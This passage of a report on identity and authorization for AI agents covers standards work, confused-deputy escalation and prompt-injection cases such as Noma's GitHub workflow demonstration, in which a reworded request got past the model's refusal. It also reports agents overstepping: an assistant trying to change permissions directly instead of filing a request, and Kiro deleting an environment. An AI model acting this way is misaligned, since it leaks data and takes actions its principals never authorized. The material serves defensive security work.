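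Microsoft's list of permitted roles now includes Security Reader, which the testers had noticed was missing and proposed adding. The beta version of Microsoft Graph also shows the permissions an agent identity inherits, a feature Semperis describes as recent. The stable version did not show them when Semperis compared the two, so an audit tool that relies on it can still report 2 permissions for an agent that has 7. These changes make permissions easier to see but do not reduce what the blueprint's owner can do.

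### Where the standards stand

Entra's objects are specific to Microsoft, but a company whose agents use several vendors' services needs identities that all of those services recognise. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project on this at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which would build examples with commercial products and publish a practice guide. The project would use existing standards, including OAuth for access, SPIFFE for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM for creating and removing accounts across systems.

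The project would begin with agents inside an organisation and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would help Ana's company manage its own invoice agent but not a supplier's agent that contacts the accounts department. The paper also raises the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. This is the problem of writing down P_task, which a better identity does not solve.

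The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a published summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.

*Back to the Future* also draws on the responses. NIST reports that organisations and identity vendors agree on treating agents as entities with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. In practice, many people give an agent their own password. NIST expects this habit to be hardest to change in consumer settings, where services have little control over the agents that contact them. People will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

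In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which contains ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles require each agent to have an accountable identity that can be traced to whoever launched it. Its access must be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it must be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet meet every principle. The programme for Galluzzo's conference session on 10 November still described the demonstration project as planned.

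The IETF is working on the same problem at the level of internet protocols. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes best practices for applying existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols. Its authors work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and the identity provider Okta. By 9 September 2026, the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) had adopted the draft, which continues under the name draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has taken on the work, but the text can still change considerably, and the IETF may not publish a final version.

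SecureW2, a vendor in this market, summarises the March version of the draft in *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*. The draft treated an agent as a workload (a running program) and gave it exactly one WIMSE identifier. It rejected static API keys as agent identity and required cryptographically bound credentials.

The IETF draft covers how a program proves its identity to a service, which an agent's program can do like any other. Microsoft's view that agents need something other than the accounts of ordinary programs seems to conflict with this, but its objections to service principals are about sponsors, logs and managing many accounts. A company could use the IETF's method for the credential and still need a register with an owner and an end date for each agent.

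### What a registered agent can still do

Suppose Ana's company moves the invoice agent from svc-finance to agent-invoice-07, which has its own key and a sponsor who has agreed to the role. To avoid breaking anything, an administrator copies the service account's 40 permissions to the new account. The agent's actions now appear in the log under its own account, and the company can disable it without stopping other programs. But the agent can still perform 31 actions that Ana is not allowed to perform and 38 that the task does not need.

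The company can now remove those 38, but somebody still has to identify them, and do so again whenever the agent's job changes. NIST similarly says that an organisation does not solve overly broad access just by adopting a modern authorization system. It adds that even an agent with tightly limited permissions may come across forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

A verified identity also does not protect the agent from manipulation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. A forged invoice with hidden instructions for the agent adds text to the model's input without changing the code, so the agent still passes the check and signs its requests with the correct key.

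The new identity also doesn't stop Ana from using the agent to do things she isn't permitted to do, because the accounting system still checks only the agent's permissions.

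## Users who gain access through a more privileged agent

Ana is allowed to draft payments but not approve them. The invoice agent can do both, because it still has the 40 permissions copied from the old service account. Suppose Ana types "please get invoice 2093 paid today". The model produces a request to approve the payment, and the surrounding program attaches the agent's credential. The accounting system accepts the request because the agent has permission to approve payments, and the money is sent. Ana hasn't tricked anyone, and she may assume that the company set the agent up to do this.

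The accounting system checked only the agent's permissions, so the result would have been the same for the head of finance or an intern. Ana gains 31 actions through the agent, and people with fewer rights tend to gain more. A trainee who shares only 3 permitted actions with the agent gains 37.

Privilege escalation is harder to notice when the agent only reads data, because the user sees only an answer. The security vendor Wing Security gives an example in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. In it, a company gives its marketing agent broad access to customer data so that it can serve several roles. John, a new hire with limited permissions, asks the agent to analyse why customers leave, and the answer includes sensitive details about particular customers. According to the article, nothing was misconfigured. But somebody decided to let John use an agent whose account could read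 those records.

When an agent reaches a service through an MCP server, the service cannot identify the user behind a request, as with the proxies that use one client ID. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes three server designs. Some servers check nothing. Others obtain authorization once and reuse it for every later caller, so if the head of finance authorizes the server on Monday, Ana's agent can act under that authorization on Tuesday. A smaller number tie the authorization to the caller.

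Researchers analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found missing, cached or reused authorization in 2,846 of them, or 46.4%. They counted servers with risky code, not incidents. Reusing authorization may also do little harm on a server that only one person can reach.

### The confused deputy condition for agents

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe this kind of escalation with a permission graph. Users, agents, files and databases are points in the graph, and an arrow from a user to a database means that the user may access it. R is the set of all arrows. When an agent's action accesses a target for a logged-in user, it is a confused deputy attack if:

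(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

In their example, an employee types "show me all employee salaries". She isn't allowed to access the HR database, but the agent is, for administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permissions when it should use hers. The condition does not depend on intent, so Ana's innocent request for a payment also meets it.

An arrow in the graph does not record which operation it permits, so the condition can miss some escalations. For example, Ana may read a supplier's record but not change the bank details in it. If the graph shows the whole record as one point, she has an arrow to it, and the condition does not flag an agent that changes the details for her. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) avoids this by defining a privilege as a pair, such as a file and the right to write to it. It also counts a case as escalation only if the deputy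 uses the privilege because of the user's request. If the agent approves a batch of payments every night on the finance department's orders, Ana has not escalated just because her invoice was in the batch.

Siu and colleagues classify the confused deputy as a failure of source authorization, meaning that the agent carried out an instruction from somebody not entitled to give it. But their formula for this property only tests whether the source has logged in, so the employee who asks for the salaries would pass. Her login establishes who she is, but the system still has to check whether she may see the data.

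### Agents that run on their maker's access

A shared agent may also run on an employee's personal account. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little programming, an agent's builder can connect its tools with their own login. Microsoft (2026) lists this among ten common configuration mistakes because every user of the agent then inherits the builder's permissions.

Suppose the head of finance builds an agent for her own use, tests it with her login and then publishes it to the department. When her colleague Ana uses it, the accounting system receives the head of finance's credential and logs the action under the head of finance's name. Whenever the head of finance gains new rights, Ana can do more through the agent, even though nobody has changed it.

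Makers often leave an agent running on their own login by accident. They use it for convenience during testing, or because certain tools default to it, and the agent keeps that access after publication. Microsoft writes that Copilot Studio now uses the end user's credentials by default and warns makers who switch to their own. Makers can still switch unless an administrator removes the option. According to Microsoft's documentation, removing it takes effect immediately for every agent in the chosen environment, and each user must then sign in to the connected services. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working because no user is there to sign in.

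OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that when a company's shared agent runs in ChatGPT, it can use each person's own connection to an app if the app supports this. In Slack, the agent generally uses a shared connection or one that its builder configured, because Slack cannot pause the run to authenticate each user. The same agent might therefore act with Ana's own permissions when she uses it in ChatGPT, but with somebody else's when she uses it in Slack. A company can limit who may publish agents with shared connections.

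For shared connections, OpenAI advises builders to use a service account with limited access instead of a personal one. This keeps the builder's own mailbox and files out of reach, but everyone who uses the agent still gets the same rights.

Microsoft also describes a help-desk agent that a support employee connects to an internal database. The employee doesn't require users to log in, since the agent is only for colleagues. This makes the problem harder to fix later, because the company can't check users' rights without verifying who they are. If the employee leaves, the agent may keep running with nobody responsible for it.

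### A hypothetical procurement agent

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describes a hypothetical case with higher stakes, in which an organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and vendor communication. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents begin to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.

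An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in an AI agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker then uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments, which a normal user could not do. No alerts go off, and the audit logs look legitimate.

The attacker in this story is an outsider, but the requests would work just as well from an employee who can message the agent. The guidance describes such a user as manipulating the agent. But Ana got her payment approved with a polite request, so the problem is more common than that description suggests. A calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, one of the guidance's examples of overly broad permissions, could also reveal a confidential meeting to someone who just wants to find a free hour.

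### Why access to a tool does not settle who may use it

A developer who builds an agent chooses which tools the model can call. The independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this capability gating and distinguishes it from per-call authorization, which decides whether a particular call with particular values may go ahead. Mellafe Zuvic examined fixed versions of the public code for LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are libraries for building agents, and for the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe.

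The audit asked whether the software, by default, compares the values in a model's tool call with a policy before running the tool, and refuses the call if the comparison fails. None of the three did:

- LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks that the input has the right format, and runs it. Developers can add a human approval step, but it is not the default.
- LlamaIndex checks that a tool with that name exists and passes it the model's values.
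- The Stripe toolkit restricts the available actions with a fixed list and the scope of an API key, but it forwards values such as the amount and the customer unchecked. The audit did not cover checks that Stripe's remote servers might add.

For the demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed tool call to stand in for the output of a manipulated model. The call was to change a merchant's payout account to acct_ATTACKER_999. LangChain carried out the change on a mock payment system, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. The attacker's account number was well formed, so it passed the format check.

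The researcher then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a control built for the study. ScopeGate compares the values with a list that the operator wrote in advance. Only acct_MERCHANT_001 was on the list, so it refused the call and the tool never ran. ScopeGate also refuses tools that its policy doesn't cover, amounts above a ceiling, and calls that lack a required key against accidental repetition. Further tests gave these results:

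| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get past the rules, such as altered spellings and odd amounts | 0 succeeded |
| 40 rounds in which an attacking model saw the reason for each refusal and tried again | 29 unauthorized attempts, 0 succeeded |
| 10 legitimate requests | 0 refused |
| 10 trials of a payment agent using the Latam-GPT model | The model attempted an unauthorized payout in all 10, and ScopeGate refused all 10 |

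The prepared attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version of ScopeGate. It accepted NaN ("not a number") as a payment amount because the comparison "NaN is greater than the ceiling" is false. The current version requires a finite number within the permitted range. The researcher designed both the control and the tests, so the zeros apply only to these attacks.

The study tests an attacker whose text changes the values in a call, not a user with too few rights, but its argument also applies to Ana. The developer's list of tools is the same for every user, and a call contains only the tool's name and some values. Suppose the agent has a payroll tool that takes an employee's name and returns a salary. Ana's requests for her own salary and the chief executive's use the same tool and differ only in the name, so allowing the agent to use the tool allows both.

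ScopeGate might not stop Ana either. Its published algorithm applies rules to the tool and the values, and uses nothing from the surrounding context except the key that prevents repetition. If the operator's list includes every employee, Ana still gets the chief executive's salary. To stop her, a rule has to take her own rights into account.

### Okta's payroll test

Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026), a demonstration for a product the company sells, tested a payroll agent in this situation. The mock finance server had three scopes: reading one's own pay, reading everyone's pay, and changing anyone's pay. For each of three employees, the agent requested the first scope, then the first two, then all three.

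In one setup, the agent used a service app, Okta's term for an application registration meant for traffic between programs. In the other, the agent had its own identity and used Cross-App Access, a login flow that Okta co-authored.

| Employee | Permitted | Most the service app received | Most the agent with its own identity received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, engineer | Read own pay | Read and change everyone's pay | Read own pay |
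| Alice, compensation planner | Read everyone's pay | Read and change everyone's pay | Read everyone's pay |
| Bob, chief financial officer's office | Read and change everyone's pay | Read and change everyone's pay | Read and change everyone's pay |

Three of the nine requests, two from Charlie and one from Alice, went beyond what the employee was allowed to do. The login service granted all three to the service app but refused them when the agent had its own identity. Bob, the control, already had all three rights, so there was nothing to escalate.

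The login service applied a different check in each of the two setups, although Okta says that only the identity model changed. For the service app, it compared each request with the app's own rights, which covered all three scopes. With Cross-App Access, it also evaluated the employee's rights. This second check stopped Charlie, not the separate identity by itself.

The tokens Okta published support this reading. The service app's token for reading everyone's pay lists Charlie as its subject, so the login service had his name and still granted a right he does not have. An administrator could have limited the service app to reading each user's own pay, but then Alice and Bob could not have used the agent for their work.

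### Why telling the model to refuse is not an access check

Ana's company could instruct the model to refuse requests that go beyond the user's rights. Models do not reliably check those rights on their own. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated workplaces in which one agent passed an employee's harmless questions to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. They tested ten models in nine runs each, and restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs. The specialist agent could have asked what the employee was allowed to see, but it never did.

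In the 30 runs about HR data, the agents never disclosed pay, but 21 answers included performance ratings, and 21 included whether somebody was on a performance improvement plan or watch list. The models may have relied on a general sense that salaries are private instead of on the company's rules. When the researchers changed the software to pass along the employee's permissions with the question, the answers contained no restricted information in 20 runs with one model.

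*EAIR* does not show how well an explicit instruction to refuse would work. It would probably help, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that training generally does not teach a model to question the authority of whoever gives it instructions. The model also cannot verify what Ana types, such as a claim that the head of finance has approved her request. The surrounding program can add Ana's verified name and rights to the prompt, which gives the model better information but still leaves the decision to the model.

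Tymshare's operating system applied the same rule every time, even though it was the wrong rule for the billing file. An agent's decision depends on the wording of the prompt and partly on chance, a difference that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also points out. Suppose the model wrongly complies with 1 in 100 forbidden requests. If the attempts are independent, a user who tries 50 times succeeds at least once with this probability:

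1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

A user who rewords the request after each refusal may succeed more often than that. An access check with the right rule blocks all 50. The instruction is still useful because the model can explain to Ana why it won't approve a payment and whom she should ask, but the accounting system has to be able to block the payment when the model doesn't refuse.

### Agents that need more rights than their users

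Some agents are useful because they can do things their users cannot. For example, an employee who has forgotten her password may have no right to change entries in the company's directory, but a help-desk agent with that right can reset it for her. Under the condition from Siu and colleagues, however, every successful reset would count as a confused deputy attack, because the employee lacks access to the directory, the agent has it, and the action goes through. Their remedy, having the agent act with the user's permissions, would make the reset impossible.

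The company does want her to have a new password. It can express this by treating "reset my own password" as a separate operation that every employee may request, with its own rule. The agent then needs no general right to change the directory. It can only call a small program that does the following:

1. It confirms who the employee is outside the conversation, for example with a code sent to the phone number on file.
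2. It resets the password of that person's account and no other.
3. It sends the reset link to the contact details on file, never to an address from the chat.

The model does not supply an account name, so no wording can make it reset the chief executive's password through the employee's session. The program can also refuse to reset administrators' accounts, which would be the most valuable to an attacker. The company still has to protect the process for changing the phone number on file, because anyone who changes the number can receive the code.

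Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate similarly restricts payments with a list of approved accounts and a payment ceiling. Mellafe Zuvic insists that these rules never come from a model's output, even indirectly, because the text that corrupts a request could then corrupt the rules too.

In another hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, an agent installs security patches on company devices and has broad write access to their file systems. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, although the employee is not in the privileged IT group. If the agent could only install patches from an approved list, it could not delete the logs. The company would also need a rule about who may start an installation, since even an approved patch can interrupt people's work.

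A narrow operation can still reveal more than its designers intended. Suppose the company lets the agent tell Ana whether a total matches a ledger she isn't allowed to read. The program behind the agent should return only "yes" or "no", and the ledger should never enter the model's input. Ana could still work out the total by submitting one guess after another, so the company also has to limit how often she can ask.

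## Agents that inherit everything their user can do

Ana could approve payments through the invoice agent because it used its own account. If her company gives the agent her token instead, she can no longer approve payments this way, but the agent gets all 12 of her permissions for a task that needs two. The 10 it doesn't need include permission to open her payslips.

Companies tolerate employees having more permissions than they need because employees rarely use the extra ones. Ana may still have access to a budget folder from a project that ended last year, but she has no reason to open it, and she would have to explain herself if somebody noticed. Neither of these reliably restrains an agent. The model receives a list of tools and requests whichever seem likely to reach the goal, so the agent may try a permission that Ana has forgotten she has. Michael Scott, the security chief of Immuta,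 which sells data access controls, makes this point in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He warns, without giving figures, that an agent with a user's credentials may use resources the user never meant it to touch, such as programming interfaces that happen to be available.

### How a stranger gets to use Ana's rights

Anyone who can get text in front of the agent may also be able to use its surplus permissions through prompt injection, in which text in an agent's input makes it follow instructions its user never gave. The text of an invoice reaches the model in the same input as Ana's request, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only read. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this "instruction boundary collapse" and lists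 it among six basic weaknesses behind agents' recurring failures.

Suppose a supplier hides a sentence in an invoice that tells the agent to look up Ana's salary and put it in the payment reference. If the model complies, the program attaches Ana's token, and the payroll system receives a valid request from Ana. The supplier reads her salary when the money arrives, without having an account at the company or stealing a password. If the agent had held only the two permissions the task needs, it could not have opened the payslip, but the supplier could still have tried to inflate the payment.

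Researchers have found this weakness in real products. GitHub is a website where developers store code in public or private repositories. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a May 2025 attack on agents that reached GitHub through its official MCP server with their user's own access. The attacker filed an issue (a message that reports a problem or requests a change) in a public repository, asking for information from the author's other repositories. An agent that read the issue disclosed private information about its user.

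A second case involved Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for questions about code, which runs with the permissions of whoever is asking. According to Dataconomy (2025), an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, where the normal interface did not display them. If a developer asked Copilot about that pull request, the instructions could make it search the developer's private repositories for keys or source code. The attacker's reach depended on the developer's access, which might have been one project for a new employee or dozens for a senior engineer.

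### The GitHub Agentic Workflows demonstration

In those two attacks, a person started the agent. With GitHub Agentic Workflows, a team can describe a task in ordinary language and an agent will perform it whenever a specified event occurs in a repository, so nobody needs to be present. In July 2026, the security company Noma Security published a demonstration of an attack on such a workflow, which Levi describes in *GitLost*.

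Assigning an issue started the workflow. The agent then read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's routine follow-up to a customer meeting but included a request for the contents of a file in a private repository. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the file and posted its contents as a public comment. An attacker would have needed no programming skill or credentials.

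GitHub's safeguards were supposed to prevent this leak. The model refused the request on its own, but complied after a small change in wording made it look like part of the task already under way. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that Noma used its own repositories, so no outside organisation lost data. The leaked file was a README, a project's introductory text. The demonstration shows that the attack worked on this configuration, but not how many teams use a similar one.

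Somebody has to choose that configuration. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that by default an agent's GitHub tools can read only the current repository and public ones. To include other private repositories, a team must add a GitHub App or a personal access token. A personal access token belongs to someone's account, so the agent gets that person's access, within the token's limits. A team might have a good reason to grant this, such as letting the agent answer questions that involve several projects.

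GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before the demonstration, explained that the company wanted agents to have no access to secrets such as tokens, because an attacker's text could trick an agent into revealing them. But if the surrounding software attaches the token to each request, a manipulated agent can read everything the token permits without seeing the token itself.

Revealing a secret and misusing a permission also require different fixes. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action, Anthropic's tool for running its coding agent in GitHub workflows, shielded secrets from the agent's command line but not from its file-reading tool, so the agent could read an API key. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in a later version. There was no such bug to patch in Noma's demonstration, because the agent's settings allowed it to read the file and post the comment.

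Noma therefore proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub had not added the note and had not replied to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Callahan (2026), in *GitLost*, reports instead that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but issued no security advisory.

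GitHub also filters text by its author. GitHub (2026) already listed this filter among the product's safeguards when the public preview opened in June. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that attackers can keep rephrasing a message until it passes a content filter. The wording change in Noma's demonstration is an example. In public repositories, the author filter now limits the agent by default to content from owners, members and collaborators, so a stranger's issue would not reach it.

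But a workflow that sorts incoming bug reports has to read what strangers write. GitHub tells teams to turn the filter off for such workflows, which removes the protection where hostile text is most likely to arrive. When the product became generally available in November, InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) also noted that its protections depend on how each team configures a workflow.

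Levi compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers learned to prevent that by keeping commands separate from data. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) objects that this won't work for agents, because the text people give them is meant to contain instructions. The objection applies to this workflow, which exists to respond to requests in issues and would be useless if it treated all issue text as data. Noma's advice, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, therefore includes giving the agent as few permissions as possible and restricting what it can post publicly. Those limits still hold when the model follows the wrong instruction.

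### Overstepping without an attacker

An agent can also misuse surplus permissions when no one intends harm. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, gives an example in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly.

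Nobody had told the assistant to do this. The tester wanted access, and the designers had assumed that the assistant would file a request with the owner. But its connection also offered a faster way, and the mention of a deadline made speed seem important. Vuppala's account shows that a capable agent can overstep in response to a casual remark, but he does not say whether the attempt succeeded or how often the assistant behaved like this in other tests.

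Vuppala's redesign gives the assistant a connection that can only check who has access. A separate service makes any changes to access, using a credential the assistant never receives. The application then rejects the assistant's attempt to change access, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the model's own reasoning led to it. He also suggests testing this before release by repeating the request with the same user and the same urgency, letting the assistant try to grant the access itself, and confirming that the user's permissions have not changed.

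Using Ana's token would not prevent this kind of overstepping. Suppose she asks for invoice 2093 to go out today, and the accounting system rejects the agent's draft because a colleague has already started one for the same invoice. If Ana is allowed to delete drafts, the system will let the agent delete her colleague's and try again. Ana would probably have asked her colleague first, but her permissions don't require that.

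In December 2025, an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, affected Cost Explorer, a service that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarizes the newspaper's account, in which engineers had let Kiro make changes and it decided to "delete and re-create the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the newspaper had four unnamed sources. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost of the Financial Times article, employees say that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions.

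Amazon rejected this account and attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. In another statement, reported by The Decoder, it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

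The two sides disagree about the cause, but their accounts of the permissions are consistent. An engineer had more access than intended, and a tool working for the engineer could use it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but it is harder to say whether a person would have chosen to. Amazon never released its internal report on the cause, so outsiders cannot check what Kiro proposed or what the engineer approved. The incident supports the claim that excess permissions matter when an agent inherits them, but it is weak evidence that agents overstep more often than people do.

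Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production systems. A reviewer can spot an overly broad role before an engineer or an agent uses it.

### When Ana's rights add to the agent's own

An agent that has both Ana's rights and its own can perform 43 actions, but counting single actions understates the effect, because harm often takes two steps. Each of the 3 actions open only to Ana can now occur together with each of the 31 open only to the agent's account:

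3 × 31 = 93

Neither Ana nor the agent's account could have completed any of these 93 pairs of actions alone. Most of them are harmless, but some may not be. Suppose one of the 31 lets the account post notices on a public page for suppliers, where Ana cannot post. The account cannot open payslips, but Ana can open her own. An agent with both sets of rights can publish Ana's payslip, either by mistake or by following an instruction in an invoice.

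Both grants looked reasonable when administrators made them. The administrator who gave Ana access to her payslip expected Ana to read it herself, and the one who let the account post notices knew that it could not open personal files. Connecting Ana's token to the agent undermined both judgments without changing either list of permissions. A later review of the lists would not reveal the problem, because each entry covers a single action and does not restrict what happens to the result. Some defences track where data came from, but ordinary access lists do not.

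Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on agents in automated software workflows, applies the term to agents that inherit a workflow's privileges. These agents read text from strangers, hold a token for the repository and can post comments that every contributor sees. In Noma's demonstration, reading across repositories and posting replies were both useful functions, but removing either one would have stopped the leak.

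It can be hard to tell whether an agent can send information out. In the Copilot case, GitHub normally blocked content from sending data directly to outside domains, but the attack used the company's own image proxy, which GitHub had built to load outside images safely. An administrator who searched a list of permissions for "post publicly" would not have found the proxy. This is another reason to count effective permissions and not just the listed ones.

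If the company requires that both Ana and the agent's account have permission for an action, all 93 pairs disappear, including the harmless ones.

### Whether an agent should match its user or have fewer rights

Giving an agent exactly its user's rights is easy to set up and explain. The company keeps one list of permissions for Ana, and her agent's access changes when hers does, though unexpired tokens keep the old access. The agent can do anything for her that she could do herself. People also make mistakes and fall for fraudulent messages, and companies don't usually respond by taking away most of their access. On this view, the right response to the AWS incident is to correct the engineer's permissions, which helps whether a person or a tool makes the next mistake.

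Scott disagrees and wants companies to treat agents as lower-trust identities that do not automatically receive everything their user can access, because an agent may solve a problem in ways nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. An executive at JumpCloud, which sells identity management, similarly argues in ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* that an agent's permissions should fit its job instead of copying those of the employee who deployed it. He says an invoice agent may need to read documents and update selected fields, but should need approval to change a supplier's bank details. Vuppala likewise recommends delegating a task rather than a role.

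Immuta and JumpCloud would both profit if companies followed this advice, and neither executive offers data comparing the two policies. Their argument is still persuasive for agents that read outside text. A fraudulent email has to fool each employee separately, but wording that steers one copy of an agent will probably steer others running on the same model. An agent can also send many more requests than a person before anyone notices a problem.

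Fewer rights mean more failed tasks. Suppose the company writes a list of permissions for the invoice agent, and each permission that a task needs has a 95% chance of being on the list. If the omissions are independent, a task that needs k permissions fails with this probability:

1 − 0.95^k

This is about 10% for a task with two permissions and about 40% for a task with ten. A list that works well for drafting payments could be frustrating for closing the month's accounts, which involves many more systems. After enough failures, someone may grant the agent broad access just to get the work done. The ITPro article describes how such access outlasts its purpose. A team gives a trial version an existing account or key, the trial becomes a permanent service, and the original token stays active.

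Setup also takes considerable work. Immuta's employees can build their own agents, but each agent must pass a review before publication, and each new integration needs approval. Scott adds that a security team often cannot judge whether particular data is appropriate for a task. That decision has to include the data's owners, who know what is appropriate. The accounts department could probably settle the two permissions for Ana's invoice agent in a short meeting, but an assistant that handles whatever its users ask would keep requiring new decisions.

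Matching the agent's permissions to Ana's therefore makes most sense when she watches it work on internal company documents, because she can interrupt it and outsiders have little chance to add text to what it reads. The extra work of setting up narrower permissions is easier to justify if the agent processes suppliers' invoices overnight, because outsiders write much of what it reads and nobody is watching for strange requests. The company can require approval for some actions that it is unwilling either to allow or to forbid outright.

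GitHub's defaults are a compromise between the two policies. The agent starts with read-only permissions, and separate jobs with narrower rights make the changes a team has allowed, such as posting a comment. This avoids much of the work of listing permissions, because a team can leave reading fairly broad and concentrate on the few things the agent may change. It works well against an agent that deletes a colleague's draft, but less well against leaks of confidential data, because a leak begins with reading. In Noma's demonstration, the agent needed only read access to the private file and permission to post one comment.

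## Authority passed from one agent to another

Suppose the company has limited Ana's invoice agent to the 9 actions that both Ana and the agent's account may perform, and the agent calls a document agent to read scanned invoices. This sub-agent also sorts contracts and staff files for other departments, so its own account has 25 permissions. Only 5 of these are among the 9, and this job requires just one, reading invoice 2093.

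### From Ana's request to the accounting system

Ana types "draft the payment for invoice 2093, but don't contact the supplier". Three hand-offs follow:

| Hand-off | Text | Credential | What the receiver can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to the invoice agent | Ana's own sentence | A token from Ana's login | That Ana logged in |
| Invoice agent to the document agent | An instruction written by the invoice agent's model | None, a copy of the token, or a new token | Which program is calling, and whether any token is valid |
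| Document agent to the accounting system | An operation and an invoice number | The document agent's own credential, or the token it received | Whether the credential permits the operation |

The invoice agent's model sees Ana's exact words, but the document agent sees them only if the software passes them on, and the accounting system gets no explanation. The document agent can verify the invoice agent's certificate, but the certificate doesn't show whether a message such as "Ana also needs this supplier's contract" came from Ana, from the model or from a sentence in a forged invoice.

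*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the transitive delegation problem, in which a sub-agent receives a partial description of the task and calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. The credential is valid, but nothing connects the action to what the user approved.

A careful receiving agent has to check both who sent a request and whether it stays within what the user approved. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested these checks on a simulated health insurance claim in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*. The agents used Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for agents from different vendors. A patient agent set the terms, including a maximum amount. A hospital agent validated the claim, and an insurance agent decided on it. Each agent signed its own messages, which carried a protected record of the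 patient agent's terms.

The checks rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering, including altered amounts, false senders and repeated requests. They did not reject a request in which the researchers had added the right to approve reimbursements to the permissions that the patient agent passed to the hospital agent. The software confirmed that the expected agents appeared in the expected order, but it did not compare each agent's permissions with those of the agent before it. The researchers tested this check in isolation, and an outsider without the record's secret key could not have used the gap against the complete system.

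Every component that created or checked these records shared one key, so a valid record proved only that one of them had made it. The hospital agent had this key. In a separate test, it raised the maximum from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000 and produced a valid new record, which the insurance agent accepted. The prototype used synthetic data and a fixed chain of agents. It shows what such checks can establish but doesn't measure how often real agents tamper with limits.

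### Limits that disappear without an attacker

Ana's condition about the supplier may also get lost when the invoice agent restates her request. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 600 simulated office tasks. In each task, the user asked for some work and reserved certain actions for later approval, for example with the instruction "validate and prepare only" for a batch of payments. The agents had the tools for both the requested work and the reserved actions, and nobody tried to manipulate them.

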